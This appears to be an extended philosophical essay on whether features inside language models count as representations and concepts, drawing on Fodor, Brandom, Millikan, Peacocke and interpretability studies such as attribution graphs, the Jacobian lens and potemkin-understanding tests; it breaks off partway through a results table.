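When burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm, the alarm is false because the device was built to signal fires, but nobody built the bridge feature to signal anything. Suppose the feature responds strongly to pictures of the red suspension bridge in Lisbon. One could say that it represents the Golden Gate Bridge and is mistaken about Lisbon, or that it represents large red suspension bridges and is correct both times. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A list of activations can't solve it, because it shows only when the feature was active, not when it should have been.

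One popular solution appeals to *functions* that come from a history of selection. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) gives the example of a frog that snaps at small black flying things. The habit persisted because those things were mostly flies, which the frog eats, so the function of the snapping is to catch food. A frog that catches a drifting speck of dirt has failed, even though it behaved as it always does.

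Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the internal states of language models can be about things in the world. Part of their case, as Beckmann and Queloz report it, is that training is a form of selection. It adjusts the weights to reduce prediction error, so an internal state can acquire the function of doing what made it useful. Suppose the bridge feature survived training because it improved predictions in texts about that one bridge. If it then activates in a text about Lisbon and makes the predictions worse, it has failed to perform its function.

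It is less clear whether that job concerns bridges or only texts about bridges. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone notices. People go on writing "Warsaw" after "the capital of Poland is", and so does a language model. The model now fails if its task is to say what the capital is, but it still succeeds if its task is to predict text. Williams thinks the initial training on text gives the model the task of predicting text, because this training would reward a false continuation as much as a true one if people wrote both equally often. Developers usually then train the model further using human ratings of its answers. Raters mark down false answers, so this stage can give the model the task of getting facts right.

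Coelho Mollo and Millière also give such feedback an important role. But according to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they allow that some models can refer to the world in limited domains without it. That paper also raises the question of what their project achieves by establishing reference, since they decline to say whether language models understand anything.

The bridge feature presumably formed during the initial training, and the later training merely kept it. This also complicates the two-stage story, but it need not be a problem. Feathers probably evolved for warmth before birds used them to fly, and they can now fail at either function. But nobody has traced which effects caused training to keep any particular feature, so claims about a feature's function are mostly educated guesses.

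Fodor's own solution doesn't rely on functions. His classic example is somebody who sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse". Cows trigger the thought only because horses do, so if horses stopped triggering it, cows would stop too. But cows could stop triggering it while horses still did, since the person could learn to tell cows from horses in the dark. The thought is therefore about horses, and applying it to the cow is a mistake. For the bridge feature, the test is whether its response to Lisbon depends on its response to San Francisco, but not the other way round. Neither may depend on the other, because both may come from a shared response to red towers and cables, in which case the label "Golden Gate Bridge" would be wrong.

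Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the same weights as a trained model. The two theories disagree about what this copy's features represent. On the function theory they represent nothing, at least at first, because the copy has no history of selection, while on Fodor's theory they represent whatever the original's features do. The function theory has the advantage that developers know a good deal about how they trained the original, but it has the strange result that two identical files could differ in what their features represent.

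Beckmann and Queloz also mention a less demanding view, on which a state can be wrong as long as other people can assess it as right or wrong. Language models plainly meet this condition, but it is weak enough that smoke alarms meet it too.

Yetman drops the misrepresentation condition. Others include it so that correct representation can explain success and misrepresentation can explain failure, but Yetman points out that neither does so alone. A driver who holds a perfect map upside down will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map shows only the highways correctly will do fine if she stays on them. These examples show that accuracy doesn't guarantee success, and that success doesn't require full accuracy. But the second example assumes that the rest of the map is wrong, so it hardly suggests that we can do without misrepresentation. It is more a reason not to use errors in behavior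 as the test for misrepresentation.

### Structure among representations

Williams examines another way a network might represent things, in which the relations among its internal states match the relations among things outside it, as in a map. Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that color words produce in language models with a standard coordinate system for perceived color. They found a modest but statistically significant match, with words for similar colors tending to produce similar activations.

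Williams warns that matches of this kind can easily occur by chance. For example, distances within a frog's brain activity might match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. A match counts as a representation only if the system's processing is causally sensitive to the internal relations and its success depends on how closely those relations match the external ones.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found some evidence of causal sensitivity when they studied how models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" Certain layers add a particular vector, which changes the model's provisional answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in runs about other countries pushed the model towards the right capital in many cases, for example from China to Beijing. It had no effect in 37% of cases, so this can't be the whole mechanism. But where it does work, the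 relation between the two vectors affects the answer, which researchers could not establish just by observing a match.

Patel and Pavlick ran a behavioral test with GPT-3, a text-only model from 2020. They gave it sixty examples pairing numerical color codes with color names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colors from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They then rotated the whole system, so that every code went with a different name but the relations between the colors stayed the same. GPT-3 scored 36%, although the rotation should have ruined its performance if it had simply memorized the usual codes. It scored only 13% when the pairs were randomly shuffled. The scores are low, partly because the test accepted only exact matches, but GPT-3 was evidently using the relations among the colors.

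Showing that the model represents *colors* requires further evidence. "Navy" and "turquoise" occur in similar sentences, so the statistics of color words have much the same structure as the colors themselves. The model might be exploiting a match with the word statistics, in which case the match with the colors is a by-product. Williams proposes looking for cases where the word statistics differ from the facts. For example, "Sydney" probably appears alongside "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, though Canberra is the capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which adjustment improves its performance more.

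Chen, Gan and colleagues did roughly half of this experiment in 2023. They found directions that tracked the latitude and longitude of cities, and pushed the activations away from the correct coordinates. The models became markedly worse at naming a city's country. This result is suggestive, but Williams notes that the team didn't try the rival adjustment to the word statistics. The team also scored answers by whether they were true, although these models had only learned to predict text.

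If Williams is right about the conditions, a single feature can't represent anything in this way. A detector for red carries no information about whether orange is closer to red than blue is. Representing that relation takes several states and a process that uses their arrangement.

### What a concept adds

The parrot suggests a short argument:

1. To have a concept, one must have something that plays a role in judgement and inference.
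2. An internal state can reliably detect a property without playing any such role.
3. So detecting a property is not enough for having the concept of it.

The second premise is hard to deny, given the thermostat, the nail and the component of LOOK-UP that responds only to "2 seconds". The conclusion is only that evidence of detection can't settle whether a feature is a concept. A feature could still be one, because a state that detects something may also play a role in inference.

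Most of the controversy is about the first premise, and Fodor is its best-known opponent. On his view, *informational atomism*, the concept RED is a mental symbol that gets its content only from a lawful connection with redness. Somebody could in principle have that concept and no others, not even the concept of color. One of his reasons was that anyone who thinks inferences fix a concept's content has to say which inferences do, and he thought nobody had.

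For Fodor, a concept is a constituent of thoughts. Goldstein and Levinstein add that he required genuine representations to influence behavior in ways that fit ordinary patterns of reasoning. So for Fodor, RED doesn't need any particular inference to give it its content, but a state that never takes part in any reasoning isn't a concept. The parrot's trained response therefore doesn't qualify, unless the bird has thoughts that its squawking doesn't reveal.

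Ruth Millikan rejects the first premise for a different reason. For her, having a concept of a thing is mostly the ability to recognise it as the same thing despite its different appearances. A person can recognise a friend by her face, her voice on the phone or her handwriting. Two people can do this without sharing any particular belief about her. The bridge feature looks like a good candidate for a concept in this sense, and Beckmann and Queloz borrow Millikan's term *same-tracking* to describe what such features do.

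But Millikan also thinks that the purpose of tracking is to let a creature pick up information on one occasion and use it on another. If a friend writes that she has broken her arm, you will offer to carry her bag when you see her. A language model would do the equivalent if it could use a fact it learned under the name "Golden Gate Bridge" when a prompt mentions only the orange bridge in San Francisco. The parrot collects no information about red things, so it has none to use when it sees another.

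So even two theories that reject the first premise, at least as Brandom would understand it, don't make detection sufficient, but they do change how much else a detector needs. For Brandom, it needs a place in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, while for Millikan it may be enough that the system stores what it learns about a thing and finds it again.

The argument also treats having a concept as all or nothing, and many people doubt that. Tyler Burge imagined a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects the joints, so the patient has misunderstood something basic. Yet it seems natural to say he has a false belief about arthritis, which he couldn't have without some grasp of the concept. A real parrot, Irene Pepperberg's grey parrot Alex, is also an intermediate case. Alex could look at two objects and say whether they differed in color, shape or material.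 For him, "red" was one of several possible answers to a question about color, so the word had a small part of the role it has for people.

If grasp comes in degrees, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the model has the concept of the bridge, and a list of what it can do with the concept would be more informative. But this view risks implying that everything, such as a rusty nail, has every concept to some small degree. One way to avoid this is to say that grasp starts only with representation. The nail's rust carries information about damp, but nothing in the nail uses that information, so the nail doesn't represent damp.

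### Features as a first tier of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz defend a view of this graded kind for language models. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its aspects connect. From this they derive three tiers, which differ in what gets connected:

| Tier | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | Different appearances of one entity or property | The Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures |
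| State-of-the-world understanding | Separate features, through facts that could have been otherwise | The bridge and its location in San Francisco |
| Principled understanding | Many facts, through a compact circuit that generates them | A procedure for addition in place of a memorised table |

On this view, forming a feature is already a modest form of understanding. Some features connect surprisingly different things, such as one Tarng and colleagues found for eyes, which responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in the text face ":)", and to code that draws eyes. Beckmann and Queloz think that a model with such features also relies on memorised phrases and crude shortcuts, so one has to ask which mechanism it uses in a given task.

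If connecting the appearances of one thing is enough for the lowest tier, Herrnstein's pigeons have conceptual understanding of trees. Beckmann and Queloz could accept that and still exclude the thermostat, because it responds to a single quantity in a single form. But they also include connections between a concept and the concepts that help define it, such as "cat" and "mammal". Those connections are inferential, and Brandom would say that conceptual understanding consists entirely of these. Someone who accepts the first premise of the argument above can therefore agree that language models have conceptual understanding in Beckmann and Queloz's sense, but deny that features alone provide it.

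Beckmann and Queloz discuss an objection that would undermine even the lowest tier. Any system that learns to predict data from a complicated source uses internal variables, and if it predicts efficiently, those variables must correlate with whatever in the source produces the data. Finding a variable that correlates with the Golden Gate Bridge therefore doesn't show that the variable is *about* the bridge, since efficient prediction would produce the correlation anyway.

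The premise about prediction looks sound. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers on symbols from an artificial process. The process moves between hidden states, and the current state determines how likely each symbol is. The networks were given only the symbols, but their activations came to carry information about how probable each hidden state was, in an orderly geometrical arrangement. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as evidence of genuine internal representations. Someone pressing the objection could cite the same experiment to show that such correlations appear wherever prediction is good.

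Beckmann and Queloz reply that the bridge feature does more than correlate with the bridge. They draw on accounts of representation by Yetman and Williams. On these accounts, a feature represents the bridge only if it helps cause the model's bridge-related behavior and the model uses it in a way that explains the model's success. Beckmann and Queloz think steering shows that the feature meets both conditions.

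This reply works against one version of the objection, which is that the bridge feature is a pattern that exists only for the researchers who look for it. Meteorologists could train a classifier to find jet streams in a climate simulation that has no variable for them, and nobody would conclude that the simulation understands jet streams. If the bridge feature were like that, one wouldn't expect the model to start talking about the bridge when researchers amplify the feature.

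The argument from steering works less well against a critic who never thought the internal variables were idle. A good predictor has these variables because they help it predict, so they will naturally affect its output. The critic can accept this and say that the feature is a working part of a system for predicting texts about the bridge. Answering the critic requires something like Williams's comparison between the world and the statistics of text, which steering doesn't provide. The extreme setting also limits what steering can show about normal use.

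On the other hand, the fact that prediction made the correlation inevitable adds little to the critic's case. A brain under pressure to anticipate what it will see next would also develop states that correlate with the sources of its input, and that is no reason to deny that people represent faces. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that this kind of pressure gives an internal state its function, so the same fact about training is also used to argue for representation. Beckmann and Queloz have a good argument that the bridge feature represents something, but their argument that it represents the bridge is much less complete.

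### Meaning as use in the network

Researchers mostly name features after the texts that activate them, which is odd if a feature is a representation because of its causal role. Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that the meaning of a word is, in most cases, its use in the language. By analogy, the meaning of a feature would be its use in the network, and the texts that activate it most strongly would be only a clue to that meaning.

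A feature's role in a circuit might differ from the label that its strongest examples suggest. If those examples all come from reports of medical trials, the obvious label is "medical trials". In the circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects, however, the feature might only mark a noun as plural, because nouns in such reports are so often plural. That role would be more general than the label, and the feature might have a different role in another circuit. Other features might have no sensible label of this kind. They might resemble the variable that usually counts the repetitions of a loop in a computer program. The variable is essential to the program, but it doesn't stand for anything in the input or the output, and somebody who saw only its values would struggle to say what it was for.

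A model might also have a concept without having a feature for it. Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program for thinking that it should get its queen out early. No part of the rival program contained that rule. The tendency was a side effect of many other rules working together. If a concept can be present in this *tacit* way, then neither finding a feature for it nor failing to find one shows whether the model has it.

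One difficulty with the idea that meaning is use is that if everything a feature does contributes to its meaning, no two models share a feature with the same meaning, and even a little further training changes what all the features mean. Some features seem more stable than this implies, and the bridge feature's label fits both the texts that activate it and the effects of steering. So the label may well be right, but it is a hypothesis about what the rest of the network does with the feature. One can test it by checking whether the model goes on to draw the right conclusions about the bridge.

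## Inferential connections between concepts

A model may have the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge even if it gets the opening year wrong, but it probably lacks the concept if it concludes that the bridge would fit in a teacup. Philosophers who explain concepts by their role in inference have to say which mistaken conclusions count against having a concept and which don't. Anyone who wants to test a feature's label by the conclusions a model goes on to draw has to do the same.

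### Circumstances and consequences

Brandom, following Michael Dummett, divides a concept's *inferential role* into what entitles somebody to apply the concept and what follows from applying it. A person is entitled to call something a bridge if it carries a road or path over an obstacle, and it follows that people can use it to get across. Grasping the concept takes both. Somebody who could pick out bridges in photographs but didn't know that people cross them would grasp the concept little better than the parrot does.

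Many of these inferences are *material*, meaning that they are good because of what the words mean rather than because of their logical form. From "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" we can infer "Princeton is east of Pittsburgh". If we replace "east" with "south", the form stays the same but the inference becomes bad. Even if the good inference relies on an unstated premise, namely that whenever x is west of y, y is east of x, a person who accepts this premise still has to get from it to the conclusion. If every such step needed a further premise, she would never get there, so at some point she must be able to draw an inference without adding one. For Brandom, grasping "west" consists in abilities of this kind.

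Someone can know a concept's role without approving of the concept. Dummett's example was an old French insult for Germans. The word applied to anyone who was German, and applying it implied that the person was cruel. Somebody who refuses to use the word can still know what using it would commit them to. A test of grasp should therefore include questions about what would follow from applying a concept, not only about what the person or model believes.

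Names such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" have inferential connections through substitution. If the Golden Gate Bridge is the orange bridge in San Francisco, then whatever is true of one is true of the other, so the inference works in both directions. Inferences between general terms often work in only one direction. For example, "is a bridge" follows from "is a suspension bridge", but not the reverse.

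Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that Brandom's theory suits language models better than rival theories do. The theory explains meaning through norms and inferences among language users, so one can apply it without first settling whether models have minds or intentions. They reject the view that a sentence's meaning lies in the conditions that make it true, partly because that view would imply that models produce language without meaning, which they find counterintuitive. But people who make the statistical-pattern charge already believe that models do this, so the argument will persuade only readers who already reject the charge.

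Christopher Peacocke requires less than Brandom for a thinker to have a concept. On Peacocke's account, each concept has a privileged core of inferences, which a thinker who has the concept must find compelling without deriving them from anything else. For "and", the core consists of inferring "A and B" from A and B separately, and inferring each of them from "A and B". A person can be wrong about almost everything else and still have the concept of conjunction.

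### Drawing the line

The core for "bridge" is much harder to state. Perhaps a bridge must be built by people, but then natural stone arches and land bridges are bridges only in some other sense. W. V. O. Quine argued in 1951 that nobody could make this kind of distinction without circular reasoning. We might say that "bachelors are unmarried" is true because of what it means, while "bachelors are untidy" is true, if at all, because of what bachelors are like. To explain truth by meaning, we would probably say that "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms. But if someone asks what makes them synonyms, we may well answer that "bachelors are unmarried men" is true by meaning.

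Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore turned this into an objection to inferential theories in general. If some of a concept's inferences fix its content, and no principle separates these from the others, then it seems that all of them do. This view is called *holism*, and it has strange results. Two people who disagree about when the bridge opened would have different concepts of the bridge, so they wouldn't be disagreeing about the same thing, and someone who looked up the date would then have a new concept.

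The lack of a principled line between the inferences that matter to a concept and those that don't may not mean that all of them matter. There is no principled line between people who are bald and people who aren't, but not everybody is bald. Some inferences could matter a great deal to a concept and others hardly at all, with no sharp boundary between them. Noam Chomsky's reply, which Grindrod (2026) discusses in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, is that Quine was wrong to expect to settle by reflection alone whether some connections between meanings are special. Chomsky holds that this is an empirical question, which research on language might answer. On this view, the features inside language models could be part of the evidence.

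### Graded similarity

A holist can also say that two people don't need identical concepts to communicate, because similar ones are enough. Fodor and Lepore answered that holists have no respectable notion of similar meaning. Language models seem to provide one. They represent words as vectors, and a standard measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

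Fodor and Lepore also replied to this, arguing that two words can be close together in one space and far apart in another, and that we have no basis for choosing which space to use. Grindrod and two co-authors respond that what matters is a word's nearest neighbours, not its position. The more nearest neighbours a word has in common across two spaces, the more researchers treat those spaces as capturing its meaning in the same way. If eight of the ten nearest neighbours of "bridge" are the same in two models, the models represent its meaning in largely the same way, even if one space has 300 dimensions and the other has 4,000.

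This is a reasonable answer to the question about comparing spaces, but it requires a way to tell when two neighbours are the same. Words can be identified across models by their spelling, but features have no equivalent, so one would have to match up all the neighbouring features before saying that two models have a feature with the same neighbours.

A more serious problem is that we can't work out which inferences are good from how similar words are. "West" and "east" occur in very similar sentences and are probably near neighbours in most models, but so are many near-synonyms. We therefore can't tell from closeness alone that "A is west of B" implies "B is east of A" rather than "A is east of B". The angle between "dog" and "animal" is also the same in both directions, although we can infer that something is an animal from its being a dog and not the reverse. Grindrod describes meaning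 as an undirected network in which more similar words have stronger connections. This may be a good theory of similar meaning, and it is a kind of holism, but someone could know the whole network without knowing which inferences are good.

### Features as parts of meanings

Sparse autoencoders suggest a different picture, which Grindrod calls the *feature composition view*. On this view, the meaning of "king" is made up of features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, each present to some degree. This would explain a result from an early word-vector model, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". It would also explain why the step from "king" to "royal" belongs to Peacocke's core, since *royal* would be part of what "king" means.

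An SAE rebuilds an activation by adding features together, but that doesn't make the features parts of a meaning, though it may seem to. Grindrod compares this to printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be duplicates, and one could rebuild many words from the same stock of columns, but no column would be part of a word's meaning. Features have a better claim to be parts of a meaning than the columns do, because people can interpret them.

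Fodor had already raised a difficulty for theories that build meanings out of parts. If *color* is part of the meaning of "red", we should be able to remove it and be left with the rest of the meaning. But whatever distinguishes red from the other colors seems to pick out red by itself, so the *color* part adds nothing. Features make the problem worse because they come in degrees, and it is unclear what it would mean for a king to be half as royal as usual.

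Grindrod's main evidence comes from examining actual features. In a sentence from the opening of *Moby-Dick*, the word "growing" noticeably activates only four features in a small model. The most active by far responds to forms of the word "grow". The other three respond roughly to words ending in "-ing", to first-person contexts, and to verbs that go with parts of the body. They describe the word's role in the sentence quite well, but nearly all of its meaning is in the first feature, which isn't broken down into anything simpler. A random sample of 25 features from Gemma-2-2B includes features for salt, air conditioning systems and the "namespace" keyword in computer code, which don't look like basic ingredients of anything.

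Larger dictionaries make the problem worse. A small one might contain *circle*, *square*, *red* and *blue*. In a larger one, the training loss favors separate features for red circles, blue circles, red squares and blue squares, because each shape then activates one feature instead of two. Grindrod concludes that features aren't basic parts of word meanings and should join words as further items in the network of similar meanings. But features are directions, and there are infinitely many directions between any two of them, so the network would need infinitely many items. He replies that intuitively nothing meaningful lies halfway between salt and air conditioning. This is true, but there are many colors between red and orange, and it isn't obvious that our intuitions about meaning are a good guide to which directions a neural network uses.

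The samples are small and the labels come from another language model, so these results can't rule out that some features are parts of some meanings. But they make it unlikely that an SAE provides a ready-made list of the inferences that matter. Even a perfect list of parts would only show how the model stores meanings. To find inferences, researchers have to study how one feature affects the next.

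### From Dallas to Austin

An inferential connection inside a model should at least be a directed process in which one active feature helps to activate another that it supports, and the second then affects what the model does. The process should also depend on the question. Dallas is connected with Texas, American football and the assassination of President Kennedy, but a model that activated all of these equally whenever it read "Dallas" would be making associations rather than drawing conclusions.

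The best-known example of such a process comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, which correctly continued with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorized a similar sentence.

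To find out, the team first built a *replacement model*, which approximates the original but uses features where the original uses neurons. It has 30 million features across all the layers. For each prompt, the team added correction terms that make up the difference between the two models, but nobody can interpret these terms. The team then computed an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are mainly the features active on the prompt and whose connections show how much each node contributed to the others. After removing the minor nodes and connections, they grouped features with related meanings by hand.

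The simplified graph for the Dallas prompt contains these steps:

1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which help to activate features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features for capitals, which activate features that push the model towards naming a capital.
3. The Texas features and the name-a-capital features together activate features that push the model towards "Austin".

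There is also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker but the name-a-capital features hardly changed, and the model named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the name-a-capital features, the model produced something other than a capital. We would expect these results if the two lines of processing are separate until the third step.

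The swap experiment gave a more impressive result. The team ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded the features for California. Then, in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model's output changed to "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a memorized sentence about Dallas can't explain the answer. The process that produces Austin from Texas seems to work for California too. The team got similar results with other places, but the features for some that were not US states had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because these places fit less naturally into a process suited to states.

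These interventions have some of the same problems as steering. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which doesn't happen in normal use. Some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions is also automatic, because the method guarantees that features before a certain layer will behave as the graph predicts. They therefore put the most weight on changes in the model's answers.

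The team report that such graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are successes, and the team describe them as existence proofs. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt and what it did there, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". A companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describes the method and evaluates it more systematically.

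How much the example shows about grasp depends on which inferences count toward having a concept. On Peacocke's view, somebody could have the concept of Dallas without knowing the geographical fact that Dallas is in Texas. He could say that the model reasoned with information about Dallas, and that this leaves open whether it has the concept's core. For a holist, the concept consists of such information. An attribution graph for the step from "west" to "east" would be a better test for somebody with Peacocke's view, because hardly anyone would say that step depends on a mere fact about the world.

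### From birds to wings

*Property inheritance* comes closer to this kind of test. Someone who learns that all birds have a certain property should conclude that robins and penguins have it too. A model could answer whether robins have wings by relying on sentences in its training data, so researchers use made-up properties instead.

A model told that birds have some property could use either of two methods to infer correctly that robins have it too. It could use the taxonomic fact that robins are birds, or it could extend the property to anything that resembles a bird. The two methods give different results for penguins, which are atypical birds, and for bats, which resemble birds but are mammals.

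In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024), Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra used behavioral tests and interventions on activations to study how models extend a new property from one category to another. They found that taxonomy and similarity both matter, since models were more likely to extend the property when the second category belonged to the first and also closely resembled it.

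This is a logical mistake, because if all birds have the property, penguins have it just as surely as robins do. But the psychologist Steven Sloman found that people make a similar mistake, judging such inferences to be stronger for typical members of a category than for unusual ones. It would be harsh to conclude that people don't grasp the concept of a bird. The model's result is evidence against a clean tree of categories inside it, but it doesn't show that the model relies only on similarity.

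### Representations open to general reasoning

The Dallas example shows one feature being used in one inference. On Brandom's view, a concept should be available for many inferences, including ones that nobody has prepared for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether anything in a model is available in this way.

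Gurnee and colleagues started from *global workspace theory* in neuroscience. According to this theory, most of what the brain does happens in specialized processes, and a small part of it becomes available to all of them at once, including those for speech and deliberate reasoning. The researchers looked for something similar in Claude models by asking which internal states a model is ready to put into words. They take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience.

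Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the last layer, and averages this over many texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the activation vector at layer ℓ, and h_final is the vector at the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. W_U is the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The average covers a thousand texts, because in a single text a state might lead to a word by accident. The result is a list of words that the state tends to make the model output, immediately or later. The method also gives a direction in activation space for each token.

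When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team then measured how far the activations lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two values, which changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. This swap adds roughly as much "ant" as there was "spider", so it disturbs the model less than the clamp on the Golden Gate Bridge feature does.

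Across 50 two-step questions like this, with alternatives chosen at random from the same category, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that fits the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. This swap took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model reaches "spider" before "8", rather than that the "spider" direction already contains some "8" and so changes the answer directly.

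Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether different inferences draw on the same representation. In prompts about France's capital, main language and continent, they swapped France's representation for China's in the same way each time. The model responded with China's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, a swap gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. The success rate was highest for countries and lowest for number words. The failures mostly involved concepts that the lens had barely detected before the swap. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may be bad at detecting them.

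A 40% success rate is low for a claim about concepts in general. Still, the method requires the same intervention to give the right result in several unrelated tasks, which would probably not happen so often if the model had memorized a separate answer for each task.

An experiment with a Spanish text shows the difference between using information and having it available for reasoning. The passage never named its language. When asked for a famous author in that language, the model named Gabriel García Márquez, but after the team swapped Spanish for French in the model's internal representation, it named Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, however, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap, and it still noticed a French sentence the team had inserted. So the model must carry information about the language in at least two forms. One keeps it writing in Spanish, which is closer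 to the parrot's reliable response, and the other supports conclusions about authors, greetings and currencies.

To see what the model needs the second form for, the team removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but it hardly fell on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

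The directions that the lens finds account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, and only a small fraction of SAE features line up with them. The rest mostly deal with grammar and other bookkeeping. If the lens is roughly right, most features take no part in general reasoning, and a list of features greatly overstates how many concepts a model has. Gurnee and colleagues admit that the lens is incomplete. In its basic form it has directions only for single tokens, so it has none for the Golden Gate Bridge, whose name takes several. Anthropic also ran these experiments on its own models, though it invited comments from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory for the brain.

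### Defining a concept without applying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that models often can't apply concepts they can explain. If so, a model's representation of a concept may not be equally available for every use. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled in a missing line with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognized that the word didn't rhyme.

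"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats a concept as a set of rules for sorting objects. Let X be all the texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to the texts it counts as valid and 0 to the others, and f* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get all her haikus wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every human misunderstanding, and a minimal set of such questions is a *keystone*. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it agrees with f* on the whole keystone but disagrees elsewhere. The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

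An exam designed for people works for language models only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do. Otherwise a model can pass despite a misunderstanding that human examiners have never had to consider.

In their main test, the team used definitions as the keystone for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The team then checked whether a model that had defined a concept correctly could recognize examples of it, produce examples that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example.

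| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| All seven models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The numbers in the table are potemkin rates. For generating and editing, they are the share of wrong answers after a correct definition. For classifying, the team doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. The overall classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that models misclassified about 27% of examples, which is bad but far from failing on most of them.

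The argument also assumes that people who can define a concept can apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as part of what it means for definitions to be a keystone, but many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one. Writing a sonnet in perfect meter is also hard for people who know exactly what a sonnet is. Some of the models' failures may reflect a lack of skill, since counting syllables and matching sounds are awkward for a system that processes text in tokens. Others may be disagreements, since the examples of psychological biases came from Reddit posts and experts had to judge them. The formal definition is also strict, because a single disagreement with f* is enough for potemkin understanding, and few people interpret any concept perfectly.

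Even so, some of the results are hard to explain away. A person who can explain a rhyme scheme and see that a word doesn't rhyme would be unlikely to choose that word to complete a rhyme. On Brandom's view, explaining a concept, recognizing examples and producing them all draw on one inferential role. The models seem to have learned parts of this role without connecting them. The Dallas graph is compatible with this, since it shows only that some of the right connections exist.

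### Agreement between generating and evaluating

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, though their developers have since released newer ones. Mancoridis and Hitzig also avoided the assumption about definitions by comparing each model only with itself. A model first produces something that is supposed to have a certain property, such as being an example of a concept, and then judges whether it does. If the model judges that it doesn't, it can't have applied the concept in the same way both times.

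Since two answers can agree by luck, they adjusted the scores. If C is the observed rate of agreement and p is the rate expected by chance, the adjusted score is (C − p) / (1 − p). With yes-or-no judgements and p at one half, a model that agrees with itself 90% of the time scores 0.8. The whole study covers 491 concepts and 3,951 test cases. The six tests that concern relations between concepts, examples and properties gave these average scores over all ten models:

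| What the model produces and then judges | Adjusted agreement |
|---|---|
| A list of false attributes | 0.91 |
| A valid example | 0.89 |
| A list of true attributes | 0.78 |
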